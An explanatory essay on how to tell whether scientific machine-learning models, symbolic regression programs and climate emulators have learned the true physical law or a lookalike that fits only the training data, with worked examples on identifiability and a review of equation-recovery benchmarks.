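# Checking whether scientific AI models learned the true law or a lookalike

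## What it means for a model to learn a law

A scientific law is a relation between quantities that holds across many cases. For example, the gravitational pull between two masses falls with the square of the distance between them, whatever they are made of. Scientists have usually found such relations by a mix of guessing and fitting, and ended with something they could write down. Machine learning does not always produce a relation in that form. A programmer picks a very flexible type of function, and a computer adjusts the function's internal numbers until its outputs match a large set of examples. The resulting model often predicts new cases well, even though nobody wrote a law into it.

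Scientific AI models now forecast weather, compute the forces between atoms and simulate the atmosphere over decades. Their users want to know whether a model has learned the relation that produced its training examples or a different one that matches it on those examples. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) lists three reasons why a model may predict accurately: it has found a real causal structure, it has found a stable correlation that nobody can explain, or it relies on an accident of its training data. The three may be indistinguishable on new data of the same kind as the training data.

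### Formula finders, learned simulators and climate emulators

The oldest programs of this kind search for an explicit formula that fits the data, which is called symbolic regression. BACON, a program of the 1970s and 1980s, looked for ratios and products of measured quantities that stayed constant. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes a modern example, PySR. PySR starts with populations of short random formulas. It draws a few of them, compares how well they fit, usually takes the best, alters a copy (by changing an operation, say, or splicing in part of another formula) and replaces the oldest formula in the population with that copy. Every so often it simplifies the formulas and tunes their constants. The user gets a list of the most accurate formulas found at each level of complexity, which by default is the number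 of symbols, so 3.2 + x has complexity three. In Cranmer's view, scientists often don't adopt the most accurate formula on such a list, because they also want one simple enough to give some insight. Physicists also like short formulas because they often extrapolate well, as *VERaiPHY* (2026) mentions.

A learned simulator replaces a program that solves physical equations. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a glacier in Greenland. A conventional modeller solves the equations for flowing ice numerically. A machine-learning modeller instead collects example inputs, here the thickness and friction of the ice, and pairs them with the ice velocities that a conventional solver computes. The modeller then adjusts a neural network (a function built from many simple layers, with thousands to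 billions of adjustable numbers) until the average squared difference between its velocities and the solver's is small.

Many learned simulators take a system's current state and predict its state only one short time step later. To get a longer run, the user feeds each output back in as the next input. Small errors accumulate, and *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) warns that they can make a long run physically implausible. Some developers add noise to the training states to train the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs.

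A model trained on the results of a calculation also learns the calculation's errors. For example, chemists train networks to reproduce the forces between atoms as computed from quantum mechanics, which lets them simulate systems thousands of times larger than before. But those computations are approximate, and Smidt (2026) points out in *Physics Is Different* that a network trained on them inherits their biases. The network could match its training data perfectly and still predict the wrong forces between real atoms.

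Climate emulators are learned models that simulate the atmosphere or ocean over years or decades. In *AIMIP Phase 1*, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) compared eight emulators from six groups. All were trained on the ERA5 reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model. The groups could train on the years 1979 to 2014 and had to simulate the atmosphere through 2024, with observed sea surface temperatures as an input. One emulator, ACE2.1-ERA5, advances six hours at a time, so a full run takes more than 67,000 steps. Some emulators replace the whole atmospheric model with a network, while NeuralGCM keeps a conventional solver for the large-scale motion of the air and learns the rest. Another approach draws plausible weather states from a learned distribution, without stepping through time.

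Developers judge all of these systems mainly by a held-out test, in which they set aside part of the data before training and then measure the model's error on that part. A model that had merely memorised its examples would do badly. But developers usually split the data at random, so both parts come from the same conditions, and a low error is evidence only of how well the model will do on similar data. Henn and colleagues split by date instead, which makes the test somewhat harder because the later years were warmer. An out-of-distribution test measures the error under conditions that the training data did not cover.

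### The intended law and its lookalikes

The intended law is the relation or mechanism that produced the data and that the users want the model to encode. A lookalike is a different relation that fits the available data about as well but differs from the intended law under other conditions.

Suppose two bodies attract each other with a force of 1/r², where r is the distance between them in suitable units, and every measurement lies between r = 0.95 and r = 1.05. The straight line 3 − 2r errs by less than 1% everywhere in that range. At r = 1.05, it gives 0.900, while the true force is 0.907. If the instruments are accurate to about 1%, a modest held-out sample will not distinguish the line from the law. At r = 2, though, the line gives −1, while the true force is 0.25, so the line wrongly predicts that the bodies repel each other.

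| Distance r | True force 1/r² | Line 3 − 2r | Curve 6 − 8r + 3r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.108 | 1.100 | 1.108 |
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1.05 | 0.907 | 0.900 | 0.908 |
| 1.20 | 0.694 | 0.600 | 0.720 |
| 1.50 | 0.444 | 0.000 | 0.750 |
| 2.00 | 0.250 | −1.000 | 2.000 |

More precise measurements would rule out the line but would not necessarily identify the law. The curve in the last column errs by at most about 0.05% inside the measured range, about a fifteenth of the line's maximum error, yet at r = 2 it is further from the truth than the line is. Preferring shorter formulas does not decide between the law and the line either, because 1/(r × r) and 3 − 2 × r both use five symbols when only the four operations of arithmetic are allowed. Whether a given set of data leaves only one candidate law is the mathematical question of identifiability.

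The general idea comes from work on neural networks for images and text. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a decision rule a "shortcut" if it does well on standard tests but fails under other conditions, unlike the intended solution. In one of the paper's examples, a network detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognising which hospital a scan came from, and it did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

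Models of physical systems can also learn a lookalike. *Input-schema identifiability limits in physics-informed surrogates for mechanics-governed flow* (2026) examines networks that predict how blood moves through vessels. Blood is practically incompressible, so conservation of mass requires as much to flow into any small region as flows out. On the cohort of vessels used for training, the networks came close to meeting this condition, with a mismatch between inflow and outflow about 1.5 times that in the reference data. But they had learned how flows in the cohort tend to look, not conservation of mass. On a pulsating flow with a known exact solution, their mismatch was at least a hundred times that of the true flow, even for a variant that received the correct velocities among its inputs.

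### Three claims about one model

When somebody reports that a model "has learned the physics", the words can carry any of three claims:

1. The model predicts well: its error is small on new data from the conditions of its training.
2. The model behaves as the law would under new conditions, such as other distances, other materials or a warmer climate.
3. The model computes the law internally: the steps between its input and its output correspond to the quantities and operations in the law.

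A model can do one of these without the others, though people often conflate them. The line 3 − 2r predicts well but does not behave as the law. A finely spaced table of values of 1/r² from r = 0.1 to r = 10 behaves as the law over that whole range without squaring any distance. A model can also have the right law and predict badly, for instance if its formula has the correct form but the wrong constants. In one optics task in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a language model recovered the full hidden law, but its predictions were worse than those of a reference formula.

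Simulation researchers drew a similar distinction decades ago. Troitzsch's *Validating Simulation Models* uses three terms from the simulation theorist Bernard Zeigler. A model has replicative validity if it matches data already collected, predictive validity if it matches data before anyone collects them, and structural validity if it reflects how the real system produces its behaviour. The two sets of categories do not match exactly, since matching future data may or may not involve new conditions, but structural validity is very close to the claim about internal computation.

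Troitzsch's own example is a simulation that gave "a nice prediction (or at least retrodiction), but a poor explanation." Around 1950, most grammar schools in the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate had either a mostly male or a mostly female staff, and by the early 1970s the staffs were mixed. A simulation of about 150 schools reproduced this history quite well from three assumptions: men and women were equally likely to fill vacancies overall, men stayed in their jobs about twice as long, and new women tended to go to schools that already had more women. The actual cause was that most small towns could not afford separate schools for boys and girls, so the pupils became mixed, and then the staffs did too.

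Which claim a user needs depends on how the model will be used. A model only has to predict well to fill in missing values between measurements, or to search for the best design within the tested region. Jakeman and colleagues note that a model used for design has to be accurate only along the path the search takes.

To extrapolate, a model must behave correctly under new conditions. In the glacier example, modellers can check a simulation against the last decade's movement of the grounding line, where the ice lifts off its bed and begins to float. They want to use the simulation to predict how much the glacier's mass will change by 2100. A small error in the grounding line's movement is some evidence that this prediction will be accurate, but by then ocean and air conditions may be outside the range of the data.

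The inside of a model matters when the goal is explanation. *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?* (Hogg and Villar, 2024) illustrates this with the expansion of the universe, which Edwin Hubble and Milton Humason established from the redshifts of galaxies. The finding allowed astronomers to predict the redshifts of other galaxies, but it was important because of what it revealed about the age and evolution of the universe. A network that predicted the same redshifts would not have caused much excitement. A formula has an advantage here because people can read it, whereas the individual numbers inside a neural network, as King says, generally have no simple scientific interpretation.

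### Whether prediction is enough

Some researchers think it mostly doesn't matter what a model computes internally, as long as it predicts accurately and efficiently. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) describes this view before arguing against it. On this view, a model can be extremely useful even if its inner workings are physically wrong. The view has some historical support. Euclid, Ptolemy and Ibn al-Haytham gave successful quantitative accounts of how light passes through materials, though they started from mistaken ideas about vision. In recent AI work, too, methods that rely on large amounts of data and computation have often beaten methods built around human theory. *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* (Schmidt, Benson and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea from the philosophy of science, adequacy for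 purpose, to climate emulators. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether a model is good in general, only whether it is good enough for a stated task, which an abstract accuracy score can't show.

The same camp can add that every physical law is an approximation. Newton's mechanics is a limiting case of relativity, and classical electrodynamics is a limiting case of quantum field theory. Smidt, who gives both examples, describes approximation as a constant part of a physicist's work. If 1/r² is itself only nearly right, the difference between a law and a lookalike would seem to be one of degree.

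The opposing camp points out that people rarely use a model only within the range where they tested it. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) distinguishes a description, which covers how a phenomenon unfolds in an observed regime, from an explanation, which covers why it has to unfold that way and therefore how it would respond to a disturbance. Kepler's ellipses described the planets' paths, while Newton's gravitation explained both those paths and falling apples. Hogg and Villar similarly note that a model counts as successful in machine learning if it does well on held-out data, while physicists also expect a theory to explain data in several domains and to fit with principles they already trust, such as conservation laws. Shalyt and colleagues add the philosopher Mario Bunge's argument that a theory that only relates inputs to outputs has no parts that people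 can question separately. When it fails, researchers can retrain it, but they do not learn which assumption was false.

The point about approximation is correct, but deriving an approximation from a law also shows where it fails. A physicist who starts from 1/r² can derive the line 3 − 2r for distances close to 1 and work out that the neglected part is roughly 3(r − 1)². That is 0.0075 at the edge of the measured range and 3 at r = 2, where the estimate is crude but good enough to serve as a warning. Someone who got the same line from a fit has no such warning. Newton's mechanics is safe to use for the same reason, because relativity gives the speeds at which it breaks down.

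Much of the disagreement also disappears once the use is specified. People can trust a model that forecasts tomorrow's weather without evidence about its mechanism if its forecasts have been good every day for years. For the climate of 2100, no one can yet check predictions for the conditions in which the model will be used, and *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) treats trust and explainability as paramount for such unseen climates. Even a strict pragmatist needs another reason for confidence in those predictions. It could come from evidence about the mechanism, or from tests that change the conditions in cases where the right answer is known and check whether the model's predictions change correctly.

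## When the data cannot single out one law

Better instruments would have distinguished the straight line in the last section from the inverse-square law it was mistaken for. But two different equations can agree exactly on everything a researcher has recorded, and then neither better instruments nor repeated measurements will distinguish them.

### One wave that obeys two equations

The standard example is a wave in shallow water. The Korteweg–De Vries equation describes how the height u of such a wave changes with time t and position x:

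u_t + 6uu_x + u_xxx = 0

Here u_t is the rate at which the height changes at a fixed place, u_x is the slope of the surface, and u_xxx is the slope differentiated twice more. One solution is a solitary wave, a single hump that travels at a constant speed c and keeps its shape:

u = (c/2) sech²[(√c/2)(x − ct)]

The function sech is bell-shaped, with a value of 1 at the centre, so the hump is c/2 high and taller waves travel faster. Rudy and colleagues (2017) pointed out that this wave also solves a much simpler equation, u_t = −c u_x, which moves any shape along at speed c. *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (Scholl, Bacho and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce a general theory of cases where more than one equation fits the same data.

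Substitution shows why both equations hold. Let ξ = x − ct be the distance from the crest, and let a prime mean a derivative with respect to ξ. At a fixed place, ξ falls at rate c as time passes, so u_t = −cu′, while u_x = u′. The simpler equation follows at once. For the Korteweg–De Vries equation the shape matters, and differentiating the sech² formula twice gives

u″ = cu − 3u²

Differentiating once more gives u‴ = cu′ − 6uu′. The terms 6uu_x and u_xxx therefore add up to cu′, which cancels u_t. One unit ahead of the crest of a wave with c = 4, 6uu_x is −6.45 and u_xxx is +1.33. Their sum, −5.12, is four times the slope of −1.28.

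Any weighted mix of the two equations also fits a recording of this wave, so infinitely many candidates remain. A search that favours short formulas would tend to return u_t = −c u_x with c set to the recorded wave's speed, which fails for waves with a different speed. Suppose the recorded wave had c = 1 and a height of 0.5, so the search returned u_t = −u_x. A second wave with c = 4 is 2 units high and travels 40 units in ten units of time, but that equation predicts 10. It would need a different constant for each wave, while the Korteweg–De Vries equation contains no c and fits both unchanged.

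The second wave does not settle the matter completely, though. Solving u″ = cu − 3u² for c gives c = 3u + u″/u, and putting this in place of the constant gives another equation:

u_t = −(3u + u_xx/u) u_x

This lookalike also contains no c, and it fits solitary waves of every speed, so recordings of separate waves cannot exclude it, however many speeds they cover. Excluding it requires data from a fast wave overtaking a slow one. Halfway through the overtaking, waves with c = 1 and c = 4 merge into one hump, u = 1.5 sech²(x/2). On that hump the Korteweg–De Vries equation reduces to u_t = −(1 + 4u)u_x, while the lookalike gives u_t = −(1 + 2u)u_x. Near the crest, where u is close to 1.5, the real surface changes about 1.75 times as fast as the lookalike predicts.

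### Uniqueness depends on which laws are allowed

Scholl and colleagues treat a law as a rule for computing u_t from chosen features of the solution, such as u, u_x and u_xx. The law is unique within a class of rules if no other rule in that class fits the data. If two different rules fit, their difference is zero on all of the data but not everywhere. So for any class that contains the sums and differences of its members, the law is unique exactly when the zero rule is the only one in the class that vanishes on all the recorded features.

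For example, suppose the data come from u = e^(x+t). Its slope in x always equals its value, so u − u_x is zero throughout the data. The equation u_t = u, in which everything grows in place, therefore fits as well as u_t = u_x, in which a fixed profile moves left.

How demanding the condition is depends on the class:

| Class of candidate laws | When a noiseless solution fixes the law |
|---|---|
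| Linear | Exactly when no weighted sum of the features is zero throughout (other than with all weights zero) |
| Polynomial, or algebraic (which adds ratios and roots) | Exactly when no polynomial relation links the features |
| Analytic (which adds exponentials, sines and other functions with power series) | Whenever the features vary independently of one another at some point, though this is not always necessary |
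| Continuous or smooth | Exactly when the feature values come arbitrarily close to every possible combination |

If the solution is an algebraic function, there is a simpler test of whether it identifies a single polynomial or algebraic law. There must be no more features than coordinates, and the features must vary independently at some point. For example, an algebraic solution that gives height over time along a line has two coordinates, time and position, so it cannot identify a law with three features.

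Whether the solitary wave determines a unique law depends on the class of laws considered. Its features u, u_x, u_xx and u_xxx are linearly independent, so exactly one linear law fits, u_t = −c u_x. Once polynomials are allowed, more than one law fits, because u_xx = cu − 3u². A researcher who considered only linear laws could prove that the answer was unique and still have the wrong equation, because the true law is not linear.

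### What one path can reveal

Many systems can be described by a few changing quantities, and a recording of such a system is a path through the space of their possible values. Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025), in *When is a System Discoverable from Data?*, ask when one such path determines the law. If the law may be any continuous function, the path must come arbitrarily close to every state in the region of interest. If the law must be analytic, it is enough for the system to be chaotic and for its path to settle onto a set of sufficiently high dimension. Shumaylov and colleagues prove that the Lorenz system, a well-known chaotic system of three variables, meets these conditions.

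A conserved quantity has the opposite effect, because it lets different laws fit the same path. If a system's energy E stays at E₀ along the recorded path, adding (E − E₀) times any expression to the law changes nothing on that path. If a second path is recorded at energy E₁, using (E − E₀)(E − E₁) instead leaves both paths unchanged. No finite number of paths can therefore single out one law among all analytic candidates. But each new energy requires a more complicated lookalike, so recording paths at varied energies helps if the researcher also limits the complexity of the candidates. Shumaylov and colleagues show that building a known conservation law into the candidates can also restore uniqueness.

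Data from a single circular orbit cannot distinguish gravity from a spring. Gravity pulls a planet inwards with strength Γ/r², where Γ is a constant, while a spring pulls with a strength proportional to r, say Γr/R³. The two are equal at r = R, and a planet on a circular orbit of radius R is always at that distance. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari, 2026) uses this example to show that a formula that fits the data as well as the true law can describe the wrong physics, and is not always just an odd way of writing the right formula.

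Gallo and colleagues also argue that discovery does not need chaotic data when the candidates come from a fixed list of terms. They took Lorenz-84, a three-variable model of the atmosphere, and changed only its forcing to make it settle to a steady state, repeat a cycle or behave chaotically. They then ran PySR and SINDy, which fits a weighted sum of listed terms and drops those with small weights. On a scale from 0 to 1 for recovering the right terms and coefficients, neither program exceeded 0.25 on the steady state, whether it had 20 samples or 10,000. Both scored at least 0.99 on a large cycle by about 2,100 samples, and they did no better on chaotic data. A small cycle was harder, but both programs recovered the equations perfectly from it when given only the correct terms, though they still failed on the steady state.

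The two papers are compatible. When a researcher considers fewer laws, the system has to visit fewer states for the data to single out one. A chaotic system can visit many states, and so can a system that follows a large enough cycle.

### Sparse systems

Linear systems of ordinary differential equations, in which each variable's rate of change is a weighted sum of all the variables, are generally considered easier to identify. Mathematicians had already proved that a single noiseless path identifies almost every such system. Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus (2025), in *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations*, point out that "almost every" refers to dense systems, in which every variable affects every other. But scientists often assume that a system is sparse, meaning that most of the weights are zero, for example when they model how genes regulate one another.

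Suppose nothing influences two of the variables, so they stay constant at 5 and 2. If the first acts on a third variable with a weight of 2, it adds 10 to that variable's rate of change. The second would add the same 10 with a weight of 5. A single path can't show which of the two is responsible, whatever its starting values, and preferring sparse systems doesn't help because each explanation uses one link.

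Casolo and colleagues calculate how often this must happen. If each weight is zero with probability p, independently of the others, a system of n variables is unidentifiable from any single path with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − pⁿ)ⁿ − npⁿ(1 − pⁿ)ⁿ⁻¹

which is the chance that at least two variables receive no influence at all. For ten variables, the bound is about 0.004% when half of the weights are zero on average, 29% when p is 0.8 and 91% when p is 0.9. In large systems there is a sharp threshold near p = 1 − ln(n)/n. A reference network of 1,690 poplar genes has 99.7% zeros, just above its threshold of 99.6%, and a network for the bacterium *E. coli* is also above its own. Real genes are neither linear nor connected at random, so these figures do not prove that the networks are unidentifiable, but they do show that the dangerous level of sparsity occurs in practice.

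More runs can solve the problem. If the two constant variables start at 5 and 3 in a second run, the rival explanations predict contributions of 10 and 15. *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data* (Pan and Bölcskei, 2026) establishes how many runs guarantee an answer. For a linear system of d variables, the runs identify the law exactly when their starting states span the d-dimensional space, which takes at least d runs. In the paper's two-variable example, the first variable acts on the second with a weight of either 1 or 5. If every run starts with the first variable at zero, it stays at zero, and the two systems behave identically. A run that starts with the first variable at any other value separates them.

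This is consistent with the older result about single paths. A typical path in a dense system covers enough directions by itself, but Pan and Bölcskei want a guarantee for every linear system, including those whose paths stay on a line.

They also bound the effect of small errors. For linear systems, if the complete sets of solutions are close, the laws must be proportionally close. For nonlinear laws of limited steepness, the guaranteed difference between solutions shrinks with the square of the difference between the laws. Ignoring constants, laws that differ by 0.1 might have solutions that differ by only 0.01, so measurements have to be much more accurate than the law they are used to establish.

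### Noise and indirect measurements

Noise makes the answer less precise, and it can also hide that more than one law fits the data equally well. In the example of e^(x+t), the recorded height and slope are exactly equal, which is the evidence that the law is not unique. A little random error makes them unequal, so the data look more informative than they are.

*Robust Identifiability for Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok, 2024) extends the uniqueness tests to noisy data. Its method arranges the features in a table, computes how close the columns are to being dependent, and derives two thresholds from a bound on the noise. The result can rule out a unique law, rule out a non-unique one, or be inconclusive. In simulated tests with linear laws, the method classified unique cases correctly until the noise level reached about 10⁻¹, but it was reliable for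 non-unique cases only up to about 10⁻⁵. For polynomial and more general laws the limits were 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, because those tests need further derivatives and each differentiation amplifies the noise. The thresholds also depend on constants that users have to estimate. Such a test will therefore rarely be able to confirm that more than one law fits ordinary laboratory data.

Researchers often cannot record the full state of a system. Morina, Scholl and Holler (*Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data*, 2026) study partial differential equations (equations for quantities that vary over space and time) when the only data are indirect, incomplete and noisy measurements. Their method reconstructs the state and the law together. They prove that, as the measurements become complete and noiseless, the method finds a law that fits, provided that the formulas available to it include one. Among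 the laws that fit, it finds one with the smallest penalty, and the user can choose a penalty that favours formulas with few terms. Whether that law is the true one depends on a separate identifiability condition.

Other modellers keep a trusted equation and train a network to supply only what is missing, as the climate emulator NeuralGCM does on a large scale. *On uniqueness in structured model learning* (Morina and Holler, 2026) analyses this approach in general. If the measurements are perfect and the data determine any unknown constants in the trusted equation, the learned term is correct on the states that occurred in the data. Elsewhere it depends on the penalty used in training. Morina and Holler penalise large values and steep slopes, which makes the learned term unique everywhere. This is mathematically useful because repeated training will approach a single answer, but it gives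 a user no evidence about states that the system never reached. If the data do not determine the constants, the penalty also determines how much of the behaviour the model attributes to the trusted equation and how much to the network.

### Networks with equal scores

A neural network can represent far more functions than a short list of terms can, so ties are probably common. Different settings of a network's internal numbers can compute the same function, as Morina and Holler note, and these ties are harmless because the predictions are identical. Ties are a problem when different functions score equally well on the available data. Statisticians sometimes call such a collection of models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

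D'Amour, Heller and colleagues made the problem, which they called underspecification, widely known in 2020. They trained groups of networks that differed only in the random numbers used during training. Networks with practically equal held-out scores behaved differently in stress tests, such as tests on corrupted images. The developers' usual procedure gave them no basis for choosing among these networks, so the network they ended up with depended, in effect, on the random numbers.

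They also illustrate the problem with a simple epidemic model. Early on, when almost everyone is susceptible, the number of infected people grows at a rate equal to the infection rate minus the recovery rate. Suppose the daily infection and recovery rates are 0.3 and 0.1 in one version of the model, and 0.5 and 0.3 in another. Infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day in both, so both fit the early case counts almost equally well. But in the first version, 30% of the population is infected at the peak and 94% have caught the disease by the end, compared with 9% and 68% in the second. More early case counts would barely help tell the two apart, but a clinical study of how long people stay infectious would help, because the average is 10 days in the first version and just over 3 in the second.

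Casolo and colleagues later looked for the same effect in models trained on linear systems whose true links were known. They generated systems of 3 to 50 variables at various levels of sparsity and trained both SINDy and a simple neural network on the paths. Among the models that reproduced their paths well, the recovered pattern of links tended to differ more from the true pattern for sparser systems. This is fairly direct evidence that training does not reliably find the right law when several fit the data equally well, although both methods favored models with few links.

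### Breaking a tie

According to Gallo and colleagues, the number of samples needed to tell two laws apart grows as σ²/D, where D is the average squared difference between the laws' predictions over the states the system visits, and σ² is the variance of the error in the measured rates of change. More data or better instruments will eventually separate the laws if D is small, but not if D is zero.

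The same formula explains why held-out tests are weak here. When SINDy had only incorrect terms to choose from, it still predicted the held-out part of two of the five small-cycle recordings with a perfect R² of 1.00. The held-out part continued the same cycle, where D was close to zero by construction.

Increasing D is often easier than collecting more samples. On a nearly circular orbit, D grows roughly with the square of the variation in distance, so switching from an orbit whose distance varies by 1% to one where it varies by 10% helps about as much as collecting a hundred times as many observations. An experimenter who can choose the starting states can identify any linear system, even one that no single path would reveal. Recordings of a system before it settles down may also be valuable, because they can include states that the settled system never returns to. Researchers often discard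 these recordings.

Astronomers and climate scientists mostly cannot set a system's starting state, so they have to look for natural events that take the system into a new state, or measure a quantity that the rival laws treat differently. Otherwise they have to use prior knowledge to exclude candidates. That is legitimate, and may be unavoidable for systems with conserved quantities, but the choice of law then has to be justified by that knowledge rather than by the data. When D is zero, the data leave an ideal reasoner's relative confidence in the tied laws unchanged. And if the list of candidates omits the true law, no amount of data can add it.

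Researchers can check for some ties before they search for a law. They evaluate every candidate term on the recorded states and find the weighted combination with the smallest average square, with the squares of the weights adding up to one. If that smallest average is zero, adding the combination to any law changes nothing in the data. If it is small but positive, noise may hide the difference between laws. In the experiments on Lorenz-84, the value was zero for the steady state, about 0.00006 for the small cycle, and between 0.0016 and 0.005 for the large cycle and the chaotic cases. With settings tuned using the true coefficients, SINDy recovered the small-cycle equations perfectly from about 30 noiseless samples, but 2% noise reduced its score to 0.60 even with 5,000 samples. Gallo and colleagues have not tested whether the check alone predicts success, and it covers only the listed candidate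 terms.

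## Equation-finding programs tested on known laws

Symbolic regression programs choose from all the formulas that a given set of variables, constants and operations can form. Because the programs return a readable formula, researchers can test them directly by generating data from a known law and checking whether the program returns that law.

### How the search works

PySR stores each formula as a tree. In 20 + 70 × exp(t/−35), the plus sign is at the top, with 20 on one branch and the multiplication on the other, and so on down to t. This makes it easy to change one operation or swap branches between two formulas. By default, PySR evolves 40 populations of 1,000 formulas side by side, and good formulas sometimes spread from one population to another. The search alternates between often accepting changes that worsen the fit, which keeps the formulas varied, and mostly rejecting them.

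PySR tunes the constants during the search so that it does not discard a formula with the right structure just because its constants are wrong. It simplifies formulas only occasionally, because a formula that could be simplified may be one change away from a useful one. Cranmer gives the example of x × x − x × x, which a program that simplified immediately would reduce to zero, although a single change turns it into x × x − x × y.

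Longer formulas can nearly always fit better, so the search also needs a way to favour short ones. The traditional method adds a fixed penalty for each symbol. PySR instead penalises lengths that have recently become common, so it explores short and long formulas about equally. Someone then has to choose from the best formulas found at each length.

Newton's law of cooling, an example from *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026), shows why that choice matters. Suppose a cup of tea starts at 90 °C in a room at 20 °C, and someone records its temperature for 35 minutes. The table lists the true law and three other candidates with their constants fitted to noiseless readings.

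| Formula for the temperature after t minutes | Symbols | R² over the first 35 minutes | Prediction for two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81.7 − t | 3 | 0.946 | −38 °C |
| 86.0 − 1.244t | 5 | 0.984 | −63 °C |
| 20 + 70 exp(−t/35), the true law | 8 | 1 | 22 °C |
| 89.6 + t(0.01764t − 1.861) | 9 | 0.9999 | 120 °C |

R² is the usual score for fit:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ are the true values, ŷᵢ the predictions and ȳ the mean of the true values. A perfect formula scores 1, and one that always predicts the mean scores 0. The last formula in the table is never wrong by more than 0.4 °C in the first 35 minutes, and a held-out test from the same period would give it the same score. But it predicts that the tea cools to about 40 °C after 53 minutes and then heats up until it is hotter than boiling water.

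PySR would drop this formula from its list once it had found the true law, which is both shorter and more accurate. If the user had not allowed exponentials, the search could return only something like the quadratic. If the thermometer had errors of half a degree, the quadratic and the true law would fit about equally well, and the law's only advantage would be that it is one symbol shorter.

Programs make this choice in different ways. MOSAIC-SR, introduced by Zheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) in a paper of the same name, picks the formula with the fewest operations among those with practically zero error on validation data. If no formula is that accurate, it picks the one with the smallest error. Real measurements are almost always too noisy for any formula to reach practically zero error, so the number of operations would rarely affect the final choice.

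### When an answer counts as correct

The symbolic solution rate is the share of hidden formulas that a program recovers. The usual rule counts a returned formula as correct if it differs from the true one by a constant or if the ratio of the two is a nonzero constant. If the true law is 20 + 70 exp(−t/35), then 25 + 70 exp(−t/35) counts as correct, although it puts the room temperature five degrees too high. 20 + 70 exp(−t/40) does not count, because neither its difference from the true law nor the ratio of the two is constant.

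No algorithm can decide in every case whether two formulas are equal, so software that simplifies formulas may miss some correct answers. Kahlmeyer and colleagues therefore also compared formulas numerically at 1,000 random points, and the two methods gave the same recovery rates.

Partial credit is scored with the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct subexpressions shared by the true formula and the program's formula, divided by the number that occur in either. If the true formula is (x + y) × z and the program returns (x + y) + z, the two share x, y, z and x + y. Each also has one subexpression that the other lacks, which is the whole formula, so the index is 4/6, or about 0.67.

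A high R² can be nearly meaningless if a formula has many adjustable constants. In *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression*, Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues (2025) took a formula that a program called E2E had produced for one physics problem, kept its structure, and refitted its 12 constants to other laws with two variables. R² averaged 0.989 across this set of 14 laws, compared with 0.996 for an ordinary cubic polynomial with ten constants.

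### Public and secret benchmarks

Developers of symbolic regression used to test their programs on formulas of their own choosing, which made the results hard to compare. In 2020, Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark collected more than a hundred formulas from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. The following year, William La Cava and colleagues included them in a benchmark called SRBench, along with a set of equations for systems that change over time. They scored many programs on how well their equations fit the data and whether they recovered the original formulas. Voigt and colleagues found that PySR recovered about 45% of SRBench's 144 known formulas, while fitting a polynomial recovered 13%.

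SRBench's formulas were public, so developers could tune their programs to them, and it sampled variables from narrow ranges with little physical meaning. In 2024, Yoshitomo Matsubara and colleagues addressed the sampling problem with SRSD, which gives the variables in 120 Feynman formulas realistic units and ranges, often covering many orders of magnitude. A second version adds one to three irrelevant variables to each problem.

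Zheng and colleagues used both versions to test MOSAIC-SR. A neural network first proposes rough outlines of formulas, with blanks for the variables and constants. The program fills in the blanks and starts 24 separate searches from the resulting formulas, trying 300 small changes in each search. For each program, the table gives the percentage of problems on which its formula had an R² above 0.999, followed by the percentage the program recovered.

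| Program | 30 easy formulas | Same formulas with irrelevant variables | 50 hard formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 66.7 / 60.0 | 20.0 / 20.0 | 38.0 / 4.0 |
| SBP-GP (evolutionary search) | 87.3 / 8.0 | 86.7 / 0.0 | 56.0 / 0.0 |
| TPSR (pre-trained network with search) | 86.0 / 47.3 | 84.0 / 32.0 | 52.0 / 20.0 |
| MOSAIC-SR | 96.7 / 84.7 | 94.0 / 74.0 | 53.2 / 34.8 |

SBP-GP fit the data better than PySR in every column but recovered almost none of the known laws. MOSAIC-SR had the highest recovery rate throughout. Zheng and colleagues took the PySR figures from the 2024 study instead of rerunning the program, so an older version or different settings may explain part of PySR's deficit.

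*ERBench* addresses the problem of public formulas by keeping 1,000 formulas secret. Kahlmeyer and colleagues published another 10,000 for development. Users receive only data from the secret formulas, with the order of the problems and variables shuffled on each request, and get back only average scores. PySR recovered 29%, an older evolutionary program called gplearn recovered 5%, and the other three programs recovered practically none. All five ran with their default settings, so experts might recover more by tuning them.

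When PySR missed the true law, its answer usually had little in common with it. Kahlmeyer and colleagues interpret PySR's average Jaccard index of 0.49 to mean that its wrong answers share half of their parts with the truth, but that average includes the 29% of formulas that it recovered. If those score 1, its wrong answers average only about 0.28, hardly more than the 0.25 of a plain linear fit.

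### Length, noise and irrelevant variables

Longer formulas are much harder to recover. On the Feynman formulas, PySR recovered nearly all of those with one to three operations and almost none with more than 13. With four arithmetic operations, two variables and one symbol for constants, there are 25,920 ways to write a formula with three operations and about 2 × 10²⁰ ways to write one with 13. Many of these are equivalent, but no program can try more than a tiny fraction of the longer ones.

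Recovery also fell steadily as Kahlmeyer and colleagues added noise. More data helped, but PySR needed little when the data were clean. It recovered 96.5% of a set of 40 Feynman formulas with five samples per variable, and all of them with 80.

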